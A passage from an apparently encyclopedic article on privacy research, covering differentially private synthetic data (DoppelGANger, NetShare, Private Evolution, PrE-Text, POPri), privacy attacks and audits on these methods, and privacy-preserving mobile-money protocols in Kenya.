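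Experiments with DoppelGANger fit the general pattern. On the Wikipedia data, a membership attack succeeded 51 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. When the researchers cut the training set to 200 pages, it succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. Companies that release only a small subset of their data to protect privacy may therefore increase the privacy risk if they train a GAN on that subset.

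The 51 percent is an average, so it does not rule out a high risk to some records. An attacker who recognised one training record in fifty with certainty, and answered "not in the training data" every other time, would get the same score. The theorem also limits only an attacker's overall success, not the risk to a person with an unusual record. In addition, one customer may account for many time series, and protecting each series separately does not necessarily protect the customer.

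Later researchers doubted that the output of ordinary generators was safe. *NetDPSyn* (2024) cites linkage attacks, which connect released data to real individuals, as a reason to generate network traces with differential privacy. No single defence addresses every risk. Masking a trace tends to reduce its usefulness more than adding noise does.

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit the influence of each record on each training step and then add random noise. When Lin and colleagues applied this to DoppelGANger, it destroyed the weekly and yearly patterns, even at moderate levels of privacy. Yin and colleagues reduced the damage by training NetShare on public traffic first, so that it needed fewer noisy steps on the private data. On the backbone trace, with an epsilon of 24.24, they reported the following errors:

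| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.10 |
| Public data first, then private data with noise | 0.23 |
| Private data with noise only | 0.35 |

Public data helped much less when it came from a different kind of network. The figures are also rough. The researchers rescaled the errors to run from 0.1 for the best result on each measure to 0.9 for the worst, so 0.23 does not mean 2.3 times the original error. The results were also inconsistent. With public data first, the error rose from 0.12 at an epsilon of 27 to 0.38 at 36, although the weaker privacy setting should have made the data better.

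The larger problem is the epsilon of 24.24, which allows one person's data to shift the odds by a factor of about 34 billion, compared with 3 in the coin-toss survey. Yin and colleagues called this a moderate guarantee, but the experiment shows a substantial loss of quality in exchange for very little guaranteed privacy. Lin later developed Private Evolution, which avoids training a model on the private records.

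### Summary statistic privacy

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole dataset, such as an operator's total traffic or mix of servers, and an accurate generator reproduces them by design. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) describes how to exploit this. The attacker collects a GAN's output, sorts it with a classifier and works out, for example, the proportion of women in the training photographs, which is easier when the generator is better.

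DoppelGANger offers a partial remedy. It generates attributes separately, so an operator can retrain only the attribute generator to produce a false mix of server types. But the relationship between attributes and measurements stays the same, and that relationship may no longer be realistic if the mix changes a lot.

In their 2024 paper, Lin and colleagues developed a more general approach called summary statistic privacy. The data holder chooses a secret, such as average daily traffic, and alters the data before releasing it. The approach measures privacy by the probability that the best possible attacker guesses the secret to within a set tolerance. It measures damage to the data by the worst-case Wasserstein-1 distance, which is roughly how far values must move on average to turn the real data into the released data.

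The researchers divided the possible values of the secret into bins and released data that reveals only the bin. Adding random noise that averages to zero would not have helped, because it leaves the mean unchanged.

Suppose an operator's average traffic is 137 terabytes a day, and outsiders know only that it is between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The operator uses bins 20 terabytes wide, so its average falls in the bin from 120 to 140. It subtracts 7 from every daily figure, which moves the average to 130, the middle of the bin, and keeps the daily ups and downs intact. An attacker who knows the method learns only that the true average is between 120 and 140. If a guess within 1 terabyte counts as correct, the attacker succeeds with probability 2/20, or 10 percent.

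The cost is that the released figures can be wrong by up to 10 terabytes. Wider bins give more privacy and less accuracy:

| Bin width (terabytes) | Attacker's chance of success | Largest shift (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 5 |
| 20 | 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 4% | 25 |

Without any release, the attacker would have a 2 percent chance. Lin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of trade-off. In the cases they analysed, the damage from binning was usually at most three times the theoretical minimum, as long as the bins were small compared with the range of possible values.

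Earlier definitions required datasets with different secrets to look alike after release. That can require unlimited noise, because two datasets with different averages may also differ in every other respect. Summary statistic privacy needs less distortion because it hides only the chosen secret, so it does not protect individual customers, and the data holder has to decide in advance which statistics are sensitive. The analysis assumes that the data follows a known type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and that the data holder can describe what an attacker already believes about the data.

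## Current research on private training data and mobile payments

DoppelGANger and NetShare are meant for companies that already hold the data they want to share. But the text that could improve a phone's keyboard is on users' devices, and many users do not want to hand it over. Fanti has worked with Charlie Hou and others on ways to train language models on such text without collecting it. She also studies mobile payments in Kenya, where shopkeepers who handle the cash learn more about their customers than they need to.

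### Federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on the user's own data and sends back only what changed in the model. The server averages these changes and starts another round. Google uses this method for its Gboard keyboard. The changes can still reveal something about the user's text, so developers cap each phone's contribution and add noise to achieve differential privacy. The guarantee usually covers everything a user has written, not just one record.

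Phones cannot easily train large language models this way, because most do not fit on them. In *PrE-Text*, Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used DistilGPT2, which has 82 million parameters, to represent a model small enough for a phone. LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small model by server standards, has about 85 times as many. Even with DistilGPT2, each phone had to download and upload 82 million numbers in each of 100 rounds. Developers also cannot watch the training, which makes problems hard to diagnose.

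The researchers proposed having phones help the server generate synthetic text. The server can then train a model of any size on that text, any number of times, without further loss of privacy.

### Private Evolution

Their method builds on Private Evolution, which Zinan Lin and colleagues first developed for images. It works in rounds:

1. A public model, which has not been trained on the private data, generates random samples.
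2. The model produces variations of these samples, which become the candidates.
3. An embedding model converts each candidate and each private record into a list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. Each private record counts as one vote for the nearest candidate.
4. The algorithm adds random noise to every candidate's total and sets low totals to zero.
5. It draws winners at random in proportion to the remaining totals. The winners return to step 2.

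The public model never receives a private record, and anything it learns about them comes from the noisy totals. Replacing one record moves only one vote, so a moderate amount of noise can hide the change. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, set the standard deviation of the noise for T rounds at

σ = 2√(T · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With an epsilon of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, this is about 7 votes for one round and 22 for ten. A candidate with 200 votes would still stand out after ten rounds, but one with 10 votes could easily disappear.

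### PrE-Text

PrE-Text adapts Private Evolution to text on users' devices. To vary a sample, the server hides some of its words and has RoBERTa, a model trained to predict missing words, replace them. The server repeats this several times.

Each phone receives up to 2,048 candidates as embeddings, counts the votes from its user's texts and adds a share of the noise. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, lets the server recover only the sum over all phones. After the last round, the server prompts LLaMA-2-7B with the winners from every round, three at a time, to generate two million similar texts.

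Hou and colleagues tested this on three collections of web text and one of questions and answers about programming, each divided among 1,250 simulated users. They measured how often DistilGPT2 correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word). With an epsilon of 1.29, the results were as follows:

| Training method | Jobs | Forums | Microblog | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text from public data only | 70.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 63.3% |
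| Best federated method | 70.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| PrE-Text | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Private data without protection | 73.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 68.0% |

PrE-Text outperformed federated learning by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, but it required much less data transfer. Each phone downloaded about 1/100 as much data per round and uploaded about 1/41,000 as much, and the process took 11 rounds instead of 100.

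The synthetic text also improved LLaMA-2-7B itself, which the phones in this setting could not have trained. Its accuracy on the Jobs data rose from 45.8 to 52.2 percent, close to the 52.6 percent it reached without privacy protection. The gains on Microblog and Code were only 1.1 and 1.5 points. All of the test text was published before LLaMA-2 was released, so some of it may have been in the model's original training data. If so, the model may have reproduced text it had already been trained on.

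### From votes to preferences

PrE-Text discards the losing samples and guides the large model only through examples in its prompt. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, instead used the feedback to retrain the large model. Their method, POPri, works like this:

1. The server creates 1,800 prompts, and LLaMA-3-8B answers each one ten times.
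2. Each phone scores every answer by its average cosine similarity to the user's texts, which measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction.
3. The phone caps the overall size of its list of scores and adds noise. The server again sees only the combined result.
4. For each prompt, the server pairs the highest-scoring answer with the fifth-highest and trains the model to prefer the first.
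5. The retrained model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The researchers replaced votes with similarity scores because often none of the ten answers to a prompt received any votes, which made the choice of a pair essentially random. They paired the best answer with the fifth-ranked one because the worst is often so far from the users' texts that the comparison teaches the model little, while noise could easily reverse the order of the top two.

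The training step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to adjust a language model using pairs of better and worse answers. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, it minimises the average of

−log s(τ · [log(P(a|x) / P(b|x)) − log(P₀(a|x) / P₀(b|x))])

Here P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under the original model, and s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The number τ controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model favours a over b more strongly than the original did.

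The researchers built a benchmark called LargeFedBench using only text from after LLaMA-3-8B's training cutoff, to avoid testing the model on text it had already seen. The benchmark contains 134,000 speeches from legislatures in the United States, Britain and Canada, and 57,000 abstracts from the biology site bioRxiv. Each speech or abstract represents one user, although a real phone would hold more varied writing.

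They compared POPri with two federated methods, DP-FedAvg and DP-FTRL, and with Private Evolution. A further baseline fine-tuned the large model directly on Private Evolution's best samples. With an epsilon of 1, DistilGPT2 predicted the next token this accurately:

| Training method | bioRxiv | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No private data | 60.6% | 68.4% |
| DP-FedAvg | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| DP-FTRL | 61.8% | 69.1% |
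| Private Evolution | 66.3% | 70.4% |
| Private Evolution with direct fine-tuning | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| POPri | 68.6% | 71.3% |
| Private data without protection | 72.2% | 74.5% |

On bioRxiv, POPri closed 69 percent of the gap between using no private data and using it without privacy protection. Private Evolution closed 49 percent by these figures, although the abstract gives 52 percent. On the speeches, POPri closed 48 percent of the gap and Private Evolution closed 33 percent. Raising epsilon from 1 to 7 made almost no difference to any method, so privacy noise probably does not explain most of the remaining gap.

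A third test used medical abstracts from PubMed and a different small model. POPri reached 29.4 percent accuracy with an epsilon of 1, compared with at most 27.9 percent for Aug-PE, the version of Private Evolution from *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024). Hou and colleagues called this comparison somewhat unfair because Aug-PE used older language models and did better with the much larger GPT-3.5. Accuracy without privacy protection was 47.6 percent.

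Each round of POPri takes nearly four hours of graphics-processor time on the server, compared with about five minutes for Private Evolution. Phones download ten times as much data as with Private Evolution, but less than a tenth as much as with federated learning. Too many rounds make the synthetic text less varied, so developers have to stop early.

Gaps in the public model also limit the method. If the model generates only English and a user writes only Spanish, the user's phone still has to score English samples, and its feedback may reinforce a model that is useless to that user.

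### The convergence theorem

These experiments do not explain when Private Evolution should work. Lin's original analysis assumed that every private record appears many times in the data, which is rarely true. Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas (2025), in *Private Evolution Converges*, removed this assumption. They proved that a version of the algorithm produces synthetic data whose expected distance from the real data shrinks towards zero as the number of records grows:

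E[W₁(S, S′)] ≤ Õ(d · D · (√log(1/δ) / (nε))^(1/d))

Here S is the real dataset, S′ is the synthetic one, and W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, as in summary statistic privacy. The real dataset has n records of d numbers each, and D is the largest possible distance between two records. The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem requires records from a bounded region and measures the straight-line distance between them. It also assumes that the algorithm creates variations by adding random noise of several sizes to each sample, whereas a real image or language model produces only plausible variations. The algorithm differs from practical Private Evolution in one step. It finds the valid distribution closest to the noisy vote totals instead of discarding low totals, because a threshold could discard every vote in the worst case.

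In the proof, each round reduces the expected distance by a fraction of order 1/d, while noise and random sampling add some error back. If the first samples are already closer to the private data than this error, further rounds can make them worse. This could explain why earlier researchers sometimes found that one round was best. In simulations with two-dimensional data, extra rounds improved poor initial samples but worsened perfect ones.

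The error bound falls very slowly when d is large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving it at a fixed epsilon takes 2^d times as many records:

| Dimension d | Increase in records needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times |
| 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 128 | about 3 × 10³⁸ times |

PrE-Text's embeddings have 384 dimensions, so the theorem cannot explain its results. No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, but real text is evidently much easier.

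### Limits found in 2026

McMillan and colleagues, at Apple and Yale, offered the explanation that a language model's variations spread in only some directions, and estimated their effective dimension at only about 15. They proved an error bound that depends on the dimension of the space the variations occupy, not on the length of the embedding. The bound requires that the model be reasonably likely to produce variations in the direction of the private data. If the model cannot produce such variations, the algorithm may get stuck.

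They also found that the selection step in standard versions of Private Evolution can miss a constant fraction of the clusters in the private data, even when there are only a few and they are clearly separate. They designed a selection rule that accounts for the distances between candidates. It improved coverage of the private data in several tests on real text, but did not always beat the existing versions.

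Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), researchers at Meta, tested the privacy guarantee in *Canaries in the Bank*. They simulated a server that follows the protocol but replaces 64 of its 8,192 candidates with probes designed to reveal whether a particular user took part. The theoretical epsilon was 1.695. The best attack demonstrated a leak equivalent to an epsilon of at least 0.68 for users with ordinary text and at least 1.11 for artificial users whose records were random strings. People with very unusual data may therefore get less protection in practice than others, though still within the guarantee. A stronger attack could raise both figures.

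Another limit is that each record has a single vote, so changing a record slightly either moves its whole vote or has no effect. According to *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026), this prevents the method from varying its privacy protection gradually with how similar two records are.

Tables have been a persistent weakness of Private Evolution. Swanberg, McKenna and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to tables in *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* and found that access to a powerful language model did not always improve on established methods that work without one. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), who wanted to share school data, noted in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* that Private Evolution can even degrade synthetic data when the dataset is small and each record has many values.

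The problem may be the language model more than the voting. In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026), Tran, Backurs and colleagues, including Lin, replaced the model with simple rules that add noise to numbers and occasionally swap categories. Their version, Tab-PE, was up to 10 percent more accurate than AIM, the best competing method, on classification tasks and ran 28 times faster.

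This advantage appears in tables where patterns depend on many columns together. In one test, a record's label depended on whether an odd or even number of its features were positive, so leaving out even one column made the label unpredictable. Methods like AIM, which measure a few columns at a time, miss such patterns. They still perform well on standard benchmarks, where simpler relationships dominate.

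### Mobile money in Kenya

Mobile money lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account. Kenya has more than 77 million registered accounts. To deposit or withdraw cash, customers visit an agent, often a shopkeeper, who must check their identity each time. In *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services* (2024), Sowon, Munyendo, Fanti and six colleagues examined how to keep this check without giving the agent the customer's personal details.

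At present, the customer hands over an identity card, which shows details the agent does not need, such as place of birth. The customer then enters the withdrawal on their phone, and a text message gives the agent the customer's name and phone number. The agent writes the customer's name and ID number and the amount, time and transaction code in a paper book before paying out the cash. Users in the study feared fraud and harassment, and one discovered that someone had used their ID number to register another SIM card.

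The new withdrawal protocol moves the identity check from the agent to the mobile-money company:

1. The customer proves their identity with a fingerprint or face scan on a smartphone, or by voice on a basic phone.
2. The customer enters the amount and the agent's number, and confirms with a PIN.
3. The company sends the same short-lived code to the customer and the agent.
4. The agent checks that the codes and amounts match, then pays out the cash.

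The agent still sees the customer's face and the amount, but not the name, phone number or ID card. The company learns as much as before, so the design depends on customers trusting the company more than they trust individual agents.

A second protocol is for people who send a friend or relative to collect cash. Many now lend that person their phone and reveal their PIN. Under the new protocol, the account holder authorises the collector's phone number in advance, and the collector confirms the withdrawal at the shop with their own phone and PIN. The researchers also designed a protocol for deposits.

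In March 2024, the researchers tested the withdrawal protocols in Nairobi with 32 users and 15 agents. The users acted out the current withdrawal process and both new ones with paper models of phone screens, while a researcher simulated the phone's responses. The agents watched a demonstration. To avoid prompting privacy concerns, the researchers presented the study as a product test for a fictitious company.

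Both users and agents generally preferred the new protocols. Almost all users liked keeping their personal information from the agent, and many participants were glad not to need an ID card, which customers often forget. But about half of the agents wanted customers' details in case of a dispute, for example after paying out too much cash. Others worried about slow networks, hoarse voices and construction workers' worn fingerprints. The protocols would also prevent parents from sending a teenager without a phone to the agent.

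The study shows that the idea appeals to users and agents, but not that it works at scale. Participants risked no real money, and everyone saw the current process first. Sowon and colleagues recommended that mobile-money companies run a pilot and study fraud against agents.

### Public policy positions

The same paper contains Fanti's clearest policy position on payments. Regulators and central bankers have argued that a fully private payment system is incompatible with rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Fanti and her co-authors replied that this view could stifle designs that protect privacy and still meet the rules. They called for reassessing the assumptions behind it and for identity checks that expose as little data as possible. Their own protocols do not make payments anonymous, since the company still identifies every customer.

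Fanti has also written about digital currencies issued by central banks. Besides the two Atlantic Council papers from 2022, she and twelve co-authors wrote *Design Choices for Central Bank Digital Currency* (2020), which covers policy and technical questions.

In the impact statements of PrE-Text and its 2025 successor, Fanti and her co-authors wrote that companies should tell users how much protection differential privacy gives them and obtain their informed consent. They also warned that the people who wrote the public text used to train today's language models may never have agreed to its use. In the PrE-Text statement, they called for proper audits of that text before any real deployment.

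Fanti's own website mentions neither AI risk nor watermarking, the practice of hiding identifying marks in generated content.
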